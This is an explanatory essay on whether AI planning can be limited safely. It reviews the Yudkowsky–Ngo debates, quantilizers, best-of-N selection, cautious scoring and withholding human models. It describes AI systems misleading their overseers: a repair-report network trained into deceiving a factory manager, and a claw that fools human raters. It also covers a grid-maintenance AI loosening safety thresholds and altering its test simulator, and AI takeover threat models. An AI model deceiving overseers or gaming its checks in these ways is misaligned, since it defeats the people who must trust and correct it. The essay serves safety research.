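The robot experiments described earlier support this reply, since plans went wrong both when the simulator missed a violation and when it was exact but the criterion was faulty. RoboJEPA's criterion compares two pictures at a single moment, so it ignores what the arm does on the way and anything off camera. It is hard to see how anyone could express "do not mislead people" as such a comparison.

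LeCun's design makes faults easier to locate than in a single network, because engineers can replace the criterion or the world model and test the system again. They still have to work out what the criterion should be.

### Replacing the search with a network

Designers also have a strong reason to give up keeping the components separate, because search is slow. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, started with a planner that compared 9,000 candidates for every plan. They replaced it with a small network that takes the current state, the goal and the number of steps left, and outputs the next movement. They trained the network on recorded demonstrations in about 20 minutes per task.

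On four simulated tasks with 200 episodes each, the network succeeded in 84% to 100% of episodes and the planner in 67% to 84%. The network also used less than a hundredth of the planner's computing time per decision. It may have done better partly because it observed the scene before every movement, while the planner carried out 25 movements between plans.

Other designs keep some of the search. *LeFlow* (2026) generates a limited number of paths with a trained network and checks them against the world model. *LePlanner* (2026) corrects its plan a fixed number of times, using a procedure it learned in training.

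Nguyen and colleagues' network produces one candidate plan and doesn't use the world model to predict what will happen next. A limit on the number of candidates would not restrict it, even though it is as capable as the planner it replaced. The user can still set the goal but no longer has rejected plans or predicted outcomes to inspect.

### Training is also a search

Training searches over policies by repeatedly testing a network's behaviour and adjusting its weights to improve the score. The finished network can use what that search found without searching again, much as a chess player can memorise an opening that others took decades to work out.

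Deceptive habits can arise in the same way. Suppose a network writes the factory's repair reports one at a time, without considering alternatives or predicting how the manager will react. At first one report in 10,000 is misleading. In each round of training, the developers weight the reports by the factory output that followed, which averages 85.5 for misleading reports and 60 for honest ones. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a misleading report by 85.5/60, or 1.425:

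**odds after k rounds ≈ 0.0001 × 1.425^k**

The network misleads the manager half the time after 26 rounds and 99% of the time after 39, provided each round includes enough reports for some to be misleading. It still considers only one candidate, and it doesn't need a model of the manager because his real decisions supplied that information during training. Limiting the search or the model of people when the network runs would be too late to prevent the misleading behavior it learned in training.

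*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a real case in which researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The human judges rewarded this because they falsely believed it had grasped the ball, and so training reinforced the behaviour. The system did not need to predict what anyone would think.

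A network can also learn to plan internally. Ngo and colleagues say that a network has goals of its own if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to bring about certain outcomes. Such a network in effect has a world model, a search and a criterion, but all three may be spread across the same weights. When they wrote, it was an open question how far existing networks worked this way.

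Developers cannot set such a criterion just by choosing the reward. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, a system earned rewards for collecting keys and opening boxes with them. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers tested the system with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

### Red cars and blue cars

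In 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether training could produce one ability without others. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that drives red cars. He said developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but could not make it very good at driving red cars and incapable of driving blue ones, because both tasks need the same skills. He thought that proving theorems, making tools and manipulating people also have more in common than they seem to, and that anyone who doesn't know what they share will overestimate how easily they can be separated. As evidence, he noted that humans design cars without a part of the brain for car design, and that GPT-3 had generalised more widely than he had expected of such a simple architecture.

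Ngo replied that humans pursue goals partly because of how evolution shaped them. Our ancestors had to survive all day rather than solve mathematics problems. Genes also pass on little knowledge, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew. A network trained mainly to predict or answer questions faces neither pressure. Ngo thought such a network could understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to act on it. He pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning but barely pursued goals. Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for an AI that only predicts relies on the same possibility.

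Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He found it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem prover with no goals about the outside world, particularly if the search stayed outside the network. He thought an AI scientist without such goals would be harder to build, because a scientist has to model the real world and choose experiments for their consequences.

Ngo also suggested that a system trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky answered that one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens was later able to handle passages of about 4,000.

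The car analogy is persuasive because colour makes no difference to driving. It doesn't show how much engineering and manipulation have in common, which has to be tested by experiment. The analogy is also about what a system can do, and Yudkowsky said that a system that can drive blue cars may never have driven one. The argument is therefore a reason to expect search power and knowledge to carry over from one task to another, but not to expect a broad objective.

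Ngo's reply depends on training that doesn't reward pursuing goals over long periods. This weakness is easier to see now than in 2021, because developers now reward language models for completing long, multi-step tasks.

### Long-term competence requires an accurate world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one kind of separation is impossible. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions available and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes.

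The agent accepts any goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. It always makes the same choice in the same situation. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the agent's choices can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

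**√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))**

Suppose an agent can aim for either at most 30 heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin or more than 30, and then gets the same choice with other cut-offs. If the coin usually gives about 60 heads, a competent agent will switch from "more than" to "at most" as the cut-off rises past about 60. An observer can estimate the coin's bias from where the agent switches, and longer series of tosses make the estimate more precise. An agent whose choices did not reflect the bias would fail too often to meet the theorem's conditions.

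The table gives the largest possible error when the true probability is 0.5.

| Longest goal (n) | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best | Agent at least 10% as successful as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 subgoals | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 subgoals | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 subgoals | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent that can achieve goals with a thousand subgoals must contain quite accurate information, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, an agent in the middle row of the first column could be wrong about that probability by 0.005, so it might contain no useful information about the event.

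Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step even if its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. An agent therefore needs a good world model to do well at long-horizon goals, but not necessarily at short-horizon ones.

An experiment with 20 states and five actions yielded fairly accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state. It also weakens the requirement that agents be good at many goals.

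The theorem rules out a general agent that is good at long tasks but has a poor model of the world. It does not rule out a specialist, such as an agent that can pursue only engineering goals and might contain very little information about people. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. It doesn't constrain how many options an agent compares or how broad its own objective is, so Ngo's system with great understanding and little interest in acting remains possible.

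### Reasoning effort as a search dial

Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort they make. This setting is something like a control for search power, which the GPT-3 that Yudkowsky contrasted with MuZero in 2021 lacked. But more effort can change all three components, because a model can use the extra steps to think of more options, predict their consequences more carefully, or reconsider what the user wants.

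Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether reasoning makes a model's mistakes more systematic or more random. They usually asked each model the same question at least 30 times, then divided its error into bias, which comes from repeating the same wrong answer, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different attempts. They call variance's share of the total error *incoherence*. If the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the variance from 0.20 to 0.08, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though bias and variance have both fallen.

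On science questions and programming tasks, attempts that used more reasoning or more actions than usual for the task were substantially more incoherent but succeeded about as often. But when Hägele and colleagues turned up the effort setting on the science questions, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The second result is the relevant one for a developer, because unusually long reasoning may only indicate that the model is confused. The researchers suspect that higher settings help models detect and correct their mistakes, which would improve their predictions as well as their search.

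The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That may be right for tasks like theirs, but the study provides little evidence about deception. A model that deceived people in the same way every time would have high bias and low incoherence. The researchers also believe that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between the training objective and the intended one. Where there is such a gap, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve.

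The exploits that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied are more relevant to the question. They became more common overall with more reasoning, but both Claude models' rates were highest with no reasoning, so turning reasoning off evidently does not remove behaviour that training has made habitual.

### What a developer can set

| Component | Planner with separate parts | Single trained network |
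|---|---|---|
| Search power | Directly, through the number of candidates and rounds | Partly, through reasoning effort and the number of answers drawn; habits from training remain |
| World model | By replacing one module, within limits on features and time | Through training data and the information supplied; a general agent for long tasks cannot do without accuracy |
| Objective scope | Directly, but a good criterion is hard to write | Indirectly, through rewards and instructions; the network may learn something else |

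Many systems combine the two designs. In best-of-N selection, a developer controls how many answers the scorer compares, but each answer comes from a network that may already have learned to mislead. Similarly, if engineers replaced RoboJEPA's random movements with suggestions from a language model, the planner would need fewer candidates, but those candidates would reflect whatever habits the language model had learned.

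## Can search be limited without losing usefulness?

A limit on search is worth having if it reduces danger by more than it reduces usefulness. It is easy to find a limit that achieves only safety or only usefulness. A program that considers no plans is safe but useless. If a factory system compares 50,000 reports instead of 100,000, it is about as useful as before but still almost certain to mislead the manager. The dispute is over whether any limit between these extremes is worth having.

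### Shah and Yudkowsky on partial measures

In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky and added his own view. He agreed that plans with a large effect on the world require a system to reason about consequences, and that this is a major reason to fear them. But he thought many measures that don't solve the problem still raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. His examples included constraining how a system reasons and having it state plans without executing them. He argued that a stated plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to notice where it leads. Shah saw a real chance that such measures would work until AI could help with a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe.

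Yudkowsky still held that the danger lies in the plans, no matter who carries them out. He said developers could make the plans so weak that nothing superhuman would result, but that would leave the AI "strategically isomorphic to a rock". He also accused optimists of picturing their system designing protein factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is.

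That complaint suggests a fair test would judge usefulness and danger on the same system doing the same task. Shah has to show that some amount of search is enough for an important task but less than is needed to find the harmful plans, and that his measures widen the gap between those two amounts. Yudkowsky has to show that almost no important task has such a gap. The outcome depends heavily on which tasks count as important. Yudkowsky's standard is whether the AI helps prevent a catastrophe. An AI that halves the cost of a company's accounts is useless by that standard, but the company would happily pay for it.

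Shah also thought that AI systems would gradually get better at planning, and suspected that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. A modest delay is more valuable if progress is gradual, because people can use the systems built in the meantime.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit with a provable guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her *quantilizer*, and she presented it in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of picking the best one. It starts from a *base distribution*, a source of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by predicted score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one in proportion to its original probability.

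The guarantee takes two steps to derive. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1, and gives every other action a probability of zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now give each action a harm of zero or more, multiply it by the action's probability, and add up the products:

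**expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution) / q**

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and q is 1%, the chance of a harmful choice is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. It reaches 1% only if every harmful action is in the top 1%. In the factory, the misleading reports are all in the top 1% when the model is accurate and the criterion is broad. Under those conditions, a search of 100,000 candidates misled the manager 99.995% of the time.

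Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. The best a rule can do within this limit is to make the highest-scoring actions exactly 1/q times as likely, which is what a quantilizer does.

Best-of-N selection comes close to a quantilizer. It makes no output more than N times as likely as it was before selection, so best-of-100 has the same cap as a 1% quantilizer. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, best-of-100 averages 2.51 and the quantilizer 2.67. A designer can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 candidates and choosing at random among the best 100. That system examines 10,000 options, but its effective search power is about 100.

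The last two columns show when the limit is worth having, by subtracting the expected harm from the average score. They assume that scores are still normally distributed, that one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, and that all the harmful candidates rank at the top, which is the worst case.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Chance of harm | Net value if harm costs 100 | Net value if harm costs 1,000 |
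|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.01% | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1% | 1.67 | −7.3 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10% | −6.6 | −97 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 100% | −96 | −996 |

Raising the fraction from 0.01% to 1% lowers the average score by a third and the risk by 99%, so the limit passes the test easily. The best fraction is about 2.5% if the penalty for harm is 100 and about 18% if it is 1,000.

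The limit loses so little value because the best plans in a normal distribution aren't much better than the good ones. Suppose instead that the chance of a plan being worth more than x is 1/x². The top 1% of plans are then worth 20 on average and the top 0.01% are worth 200, so the same limit loses nine tenths of the value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews related results showing that harder optimisation keeps helping when extreme values are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as extreme errors start to dominate. A limit should therefore lose the most value in work such as drug discovery, where a few ideas may be worth more than all the others together.

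### Where the guarantee fails

The bound covers a single choice. If a system makes many choices and their harms add up, total harm is still at most 1/q times what the base distribution would have caused. Harm that depends on a combination of choices can grow much faster, because two choices with q at 1% can make a particular pair 10,000 times as likely. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base distribution that does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as 0s and 1s, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. With q at 50%, no trade becomes more than twice as likely, yet the full record could be a malicious program.

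A designer could apply the quantilizer once to the whole sequence. The bound would then hold, but the entire project would get only one factor of 1/q. If q is 1%, that is 6.6 bits of selection, enough to determine about seven yes-or-no choices over a million minutes of trading.

A quantilizer can also be unsafe because its base distribution is bad. If training has raised the share of misleading reports from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a 1% quantilizer may mislead every time. Human behaviour isn't necessarily a safe base either. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. People's actions may have large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out, and a quantilizer could multiply the bad effects without keeping the good ones.

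Rare solutions are the hardest problem, because the cap applies to good actions too. If the base distribution produces a working cancer treatment once in a million attempts, a 1% quantilizer produces one at most once in 10,000. To find one reliably, the designer has to lower q to about one in a million. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the upper bound on the chance of harm then exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. In general, if a fraction g of the base distribution's plans would work and a fraction p are harmful, the best guarantee for a system that reliably finds a working plan is a chance of harm of at most about p/g. A quantilizer passes the test when working plans are much more common than harmful ones.

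Shah and Yudkowsky disagree about this ratio. Shah's position requires that p/g be small for some important task, and Yudkowsky's implies that g is tiny for the tasks he cares about. A good base distribution helps by raising g as well as by lowering p. If a language model trained on medical research proposes a workable treatment once in 1,000 attempts and a harmful one once in a million, the bound p/g is 0.1%. Nobody has measured p or g for a task on the scale of a pivotal act.

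*When to use quantilization* reaches a similar conclusion by listing the conditions a task must meet. Doing somewhat better than a human must be good enough, the score and the human demonstrations must together cover everything important, and the score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. The system also must not make very large, unnoticed benefits less frequent. If hidden effects can be unboundedly good or bad, as they might be for a fully autonomous system, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

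Quantilization addresses one objection to modest goals, that a system satisfied with "good enough" might build a second system that isn't. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is only as likely to do this as its base distribution allows. If people almost never respond to a task by building an unrestricted optimiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so.

In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A developer can avoid the problem when q is 1% by sampling from an existing model. At one in a million, sampling takes a lot of compute, and the developer would want a method that searches directly.

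### A small dose of a flawed objective

Quantilizers protect against harms that the score leaves out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask whether a badly incomplete score can be useful at all. Their example is an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns points for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable system might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them and alter the simulator that tests the code. By contrast, a system acting at random would rarely get a change accepted.

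In their model, full optimisation of a fixed score ends in catastrophe unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But their "Goldilocks' Law" proves that however little information the designer can supply, some score and some positive level of optimisation together do better than the starting point. The system chooses a probability distribution over policies that maximises

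**λ × (expected score) − (KL divergence from the starting distribution)**

where λ is the strength of optimisation. The only condition is that some of the starting policies would turn out better than others in the real environment.

This supports Shah's position, but only slightly. The theorem proves that a safe and useful setting exists but doesn't show how to find it or how large the gain is. It also lets the designer choose the most suitable score. The starting point is what an uninformed policy achieves, a level that Marklund and colleagues describe as "useless but benign". They accept that constraining a system also limits its value.

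Developers already use the same kind of penalty when they train language models with human feedback, to keep the trained model close to the original. It protects against rare disasters less well than a quantilizer does, because the penalty is an average of logarithms and changes little when one rare output becomes much more likely. Raising the probability of a harmful output from one in 10,000 to one in 10 produces a divergence of only about 0.6 nats if the other outputs stay in proportion. Best-of-4 selection has a slightly higher divergence, 0.64 nats, but can't raise the probability of the same output above one in 2,500.

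### Soft selection, pessimism and caution

More recent methods mostly try to stop a search from exploiting errors in its scorer, and researchers have tested them on real models. *Soft best-of-N* draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 the scores have no effect, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Khattar and colleagues tried this on their robot arm, whose faulty simulator had led it to pick unsafe movements. They kept 75 candidates and tested four values of β for 600 episodes each. The table shows a good value for each fault.

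| Fault in the simulator | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too strong (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Arm too weak (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Errors in object positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Softer selection made the robot both safer and more useful than best-of-75 did. Softening it too far, to β = 0.5, lost most of the gain over no selection. With 600 episodes per setting, differences of four points in completion and two in violations could still be chance, particularly since the best of four settings tends to look good partly by luck. The best β also differed between faults, so choosing it would require knowing which fault the simulator had, and a designer who knew that would probably repair the fault instead.

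For language models, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm uses examples labelled with both the scorer's rating and the true quality to find the β or N at which true quality peaks. Someone must therefore be able to judge true quality, which is hardest for plans that people can't check.

Huang and colleagues use a stronger penalty. They penalise the average factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, rather than the average logarithm of that factor. The average is about 100 for the policy that raises a harmful output to one in 10, compared with 2.3 for best-of-4. Their method implements this penalty by accepting or rejecting random samples. Past a certain point, it stops pushing the score up, and they prove that its results don't get worse as N grows.

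They also prove that for any selection method, there are cases where it falls short of an ideal policy by at least ¼√(Cε²), where C is the average factor by which the ideal policy would have to raise the probability of its answers and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error. If the right answer is worth 1 and the model produces it once in 10,000 attempts, a method whose scorer has a mean squared error of only 0.0001 can still lose a quarter of the value. The possible loss grows as the right answer gets rarer, for much the same reason as with quantilizers.

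Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative in practice because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including good ones, although Block co-authored both papers. Their alternative, *caution*, trains a small network to reproduce the scorer's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so caution subtracts a multiple of the error from each answer's score. The system picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

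They tested it with a three-billion-parameter version of Llama on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and reasoning puzzles (BigBench-Hard). They had trained the small network only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
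| Scorer with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. But on the other two sets, the system did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the scorer. Much of the benefit evidently comes from avoiding strange answers. This helps on problems with conventional solutions but could hurt when the best answer is strange.

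All these methods work best against candidates that the scorer overrates. The high score of the factory's misleading report is correct, so better information about the scorer's errors would not lower the report's rank. Caution would penalise the report only if it looked unusual, and if the network had learned to mislead habitually, such reports would look typical. The remaining protection against harms of this kind is the cap on how much likelier selection can make any output, and that cap is loose at N = 512.

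### Can a company afford a cap?

Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that quantilizers and similar designs that limit the amount of optimisation are probably not worth the loss in performance, which would be significant because they restrict all of a system's planning. This is a judgement, since developers had not tried most such designs on leading models when the paper appeared, but it matters because Google DeepMind is a company that would have to adopt them.

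The experiments suggest that how much usefulness is lost by limiting search depends on how well someone can check the results. With an unreliable scorer, a cap loses nothing. On GSM8K, the scorer alone gave worse answers at N = 512 than at its peak, so even a company with no concern for safety would have reason to stop earlier, because it would get better results and a smaller computing bill.

Companies with a reliable checker, however, have an incentive to search more. If a program can verify a proof exactly, every extra attempt is another chance of success, and a competitor who makes more attempts will solve more problems. Software tests are only partly reliable, because wrong code sometimes passes them. Yu and colleagues say that extra computing at run time brings large gains on reasoning tasks without a larger model. In Hägele and colleagues' 2026 results, higher effort settings also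 made models more accurate on science questions. A company that capped search on such tasks would give up performance its customers could see.

Companies also search during training. Huang and colleagues note that developers widely use best-of-N selection in the later training of leading models, so limiting search in the finished model would not remove whatever habits it learned from that selection.

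Better scorers give developers less commercial reason to keep N small. On GSM8K at N = 512, the scorer alone had lost 7.7 points from its peak, but with caution it had lost only 1.5. Each additional candidate still raises the cap on harms that the scorer rates correctly and the criterion ignores.

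## Can a system be useful without an accurate model of people?

Capping a search does little to prevent harms that the scorer rates correctly, such as the factory's misleading report, which the system chose only because it could predict that the manager would approve it. Some researchers have therefore proposed withholding knowledge of human psychology from a system while leaving its search and technical knowledge strong. Such a system could design a bridge or prove a theorem, but it would know little about how to win over the person who checks its work.

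### The case for ignorance

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made a general case for more research on AI that does without human models, alongside the usual approaches, though they did not regard their arguments as decisive. They define a human model as anything a system learns from what people say, do or approve of, whether it uses this to satisfy people's preferences or to imitate how they think.

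Their main argument is that a system's work is easier to check when the system knows little about people. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its public transport. Engineers first test the system on data from made-up cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting figures. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what impresses engineers, it may have tailored the design to win their approval rather than to serve the city.

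For example, suppose that half of the system's designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system learns to make its bad designs look good enough that the engineers approve 80% of them, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. That is only slightly higher than the 50% chance that a design is good before the engineers check it.

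A system's ignorance of people doesn't solve this completely. When engineers reject a flawed design, repair the system and try again, they are running a search of their own, which favours designs that pass their inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this outer search much weaker than a search inside the system. Ten tries can make a particular design at most ten times as likely as one try would, while the system may compare millions of designs.

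They also expect bugs. If a programming error makes a system pursue the wrong thing, they would prefer that it knew nothing about human preferences. Their toy example is an objective with its sign reversed. OpenAI made this mistake later that year while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The raters gave sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write only that kind of text.

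The list of dangers also includes systems that hide their activities or manipulate their users, and a good understanding of human psychology makes both easier. Another danger is that outsiders may threaten what people value to control a system that cares about it. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might even be able to suffer.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a more concrete version of this idea, called *STEM AI*. Developers would train the system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect the network's internal activity to check that it was not thinking about anything else. Hubinger thought that the best possible solver of such problems would probably still have reasons to work against people, because it could make use of more resources. Its safety would therefore depend on the inspection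 and on whether knowing little about people made it harder for the system to form harmful plans.

Only partly limiting a system's model of people may achieve nothing, since in the factory even a rough idea of the manager's reactions was enough to make the misleading report score higher. Kumar and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion for different reasons, arguing that developers should decide at the start whether to model people very well or not at all.

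### What such a system could not do

Withholding psychology from a system's world model makes its criterion harder to write, because a system with no model of people can't fill in what a request leaves out. If a hospital asks for a quieter ward at night, a person knows not to switch off the alarms. For a system without that knowledge, someone has to turn every request into an exact specification, and people who write specifications usually forget something they care about. Kumar and Garrabrant saw no way to automate this step without modelling people.

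A system without an accurate model of people also can't foresee some of the harm it does, as with the route planner whose model contained no residents. This problem can be partly solved, because a lot of harm is physical. A system can learn what dose of a solvent is toxic without learning how to flatter a safety inspector. But it would need to understand some psychology to predict whether workers will wear their masks.

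The third loss is the ability to explain results. A system can print every step of a derivation without any model of its readers, but it needs some model of what they already understand to point out which step matters. Users would need human experts, or a second AI system that does model people, to interpret the output.

Supervision also makes it harder to keep a system from learning about people. If people grade a system's reasoning and the system learns from the grades, it also learns about the graders. Developers can avoid this by watching the reasoning without using it in training, but then they can't use training to correct it. The choice of tasks also reveals something about people, since a transport network is for passengers and a collection of puzzles contains clues about the people who wrote them.

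These drawbacks are small in some fields. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences and from known structures, and biologists use it constantly although it has no model of people. A protein's shape is a precise target that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the harder question of what to do with such a tool once it exists, since giving people a superhuman engineer doesn't by itself produce a future they would want.

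### How much does it pay to understand people?

Yudkowsky has some sympathy for this strategy. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, he guessed that the first workable approach to alignment would be 98% getting the AI to avoid dangerous topics that its task didn't require, and 2% getting it to think about one dangerous topic without devising a lethal plan. He would rather have an AI design nanotechnology than solve the alignment problem, partly because solving alignment would require it to model human psychology in great detail. He thought an AI could design nanotechnology without knowing about people, "but not by default".

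Ngo's measure compares the extra reward from modelling people with the extra reward from getting better at the task, which gives a way to estimate what happens by default. In the transport example, suppose engineers grade the designs during training and the reward is the share they approve. The table shows how much reward the system could still gain in each way, given the original approval rates.

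| Share of designs that are good | Current approval | Gain from perfect engineering | Gain from perfect persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 points | 50 points |
| 80% | 74% | 16 points | 26 points |
| 95% | 86% | 4 points | 14 points |

As the designs improve, a growing share of the remaining reward comes from understanding the engineers, who still reject a tenth of the good designs. Training's effect also depends on how fast it finds each kind of improvement, and engineering may be much easier to improve at first. But a system already excellent at its task has relatively little reward left to gain by getting better at it.

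If a flawless physical simulation graded the designs, the last column would contain only zeros. Two developers could therefore train systems for the same task but give them very different incentives to learn about people. A zero would mean only that training did not directly reward knowledge of psychology. The system might still acquire that knowledge because, as Yudkowsky argued with his example of nuclear engineers, abilities that training rewards for one purpose may also serve another.

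### Replacing "cure cancer"

Ngo's objection about chess, in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, was part of a broader test of the argument that most workable plans for curing cancer involve seizing resources. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy, and leaving the rest of the argument unchanged. He thought the argument very likely fails for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, guessed that it fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. Between the last two he put founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA and solving the alignment problem. The argument has the same structure for every task, so anyone who accepts it for curing cancer has to explain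 how that differs from winning at chess.

One commenter answered that a task is safer if it is easy or has little connection to the outside world. On this view, a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but self-contained, while founding a large company is riskier because it is both hard and closely connected to the outside world. Someone replied by asking why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody had an answer.

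Another commenter divided the company example into two cases. A program that only trades shares might make a billion dollars without being dangerous. But a company that has to sell a real product against established rivals needs a system that can outwit people, and such a system is close to realising that it could outwit its owners.

Some of them worried more about the poem than the mathematics, because it might be easier for a system to manipulate readers into praising a bad poem than to write a good one. Ngo was more confident about the poem, but his own reward measure supports their concern. The risk depends on who or what decides whether the system has succeeded.

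| Task | What decides success | Gain from understanding people |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | The rules | Small, and only against a human opponent |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | A proof checker | None, if the checker is sound |
| Making a billion dollars by trading | Market prices | Moderate |
| Curing cancer | Whether patients recover | Small in the laboratory, larger in running trials and getting approval |
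| Writing a Shakespeare-level poem | Readers | Large |
| Building a company that sells a product | Customers, staff and rivals | Large |
| Taking over the USA | Millions of people | Very large |

Ngo accepted that a very capable agent would do undesirable things when given almost any of these tasks, but he was asking about the first AI able to do each one. He hoped that early systems would be much worse at taking over the world than at science, because evolution shaped humans for something closer to taking over the world than to doing science. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line between safe and dangerous tasks lies beyond what most people can do but within Einstein's reach.

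### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One of Ngo's substitutions has since happened. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line.

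Claude is very different from STEM AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes a large language model for coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Such models first learn to predict vast amounts of human writing and are then trained to be helpful to users. Accounts of the proof refer to the system only as Claude, so a different version may have worked on it, but whichever version it was could discuss strategy with a mathematician in English.

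Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased research version to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. On a second try, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs and reviewed each other's work. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

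The employee mostly offered encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks this helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress, and suggests that the doubt may have come from what Claude learned in training about how hard open problems are. If so, human attitudes in the training text affected how Claude approached pure mathematics. Claude also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found its result.

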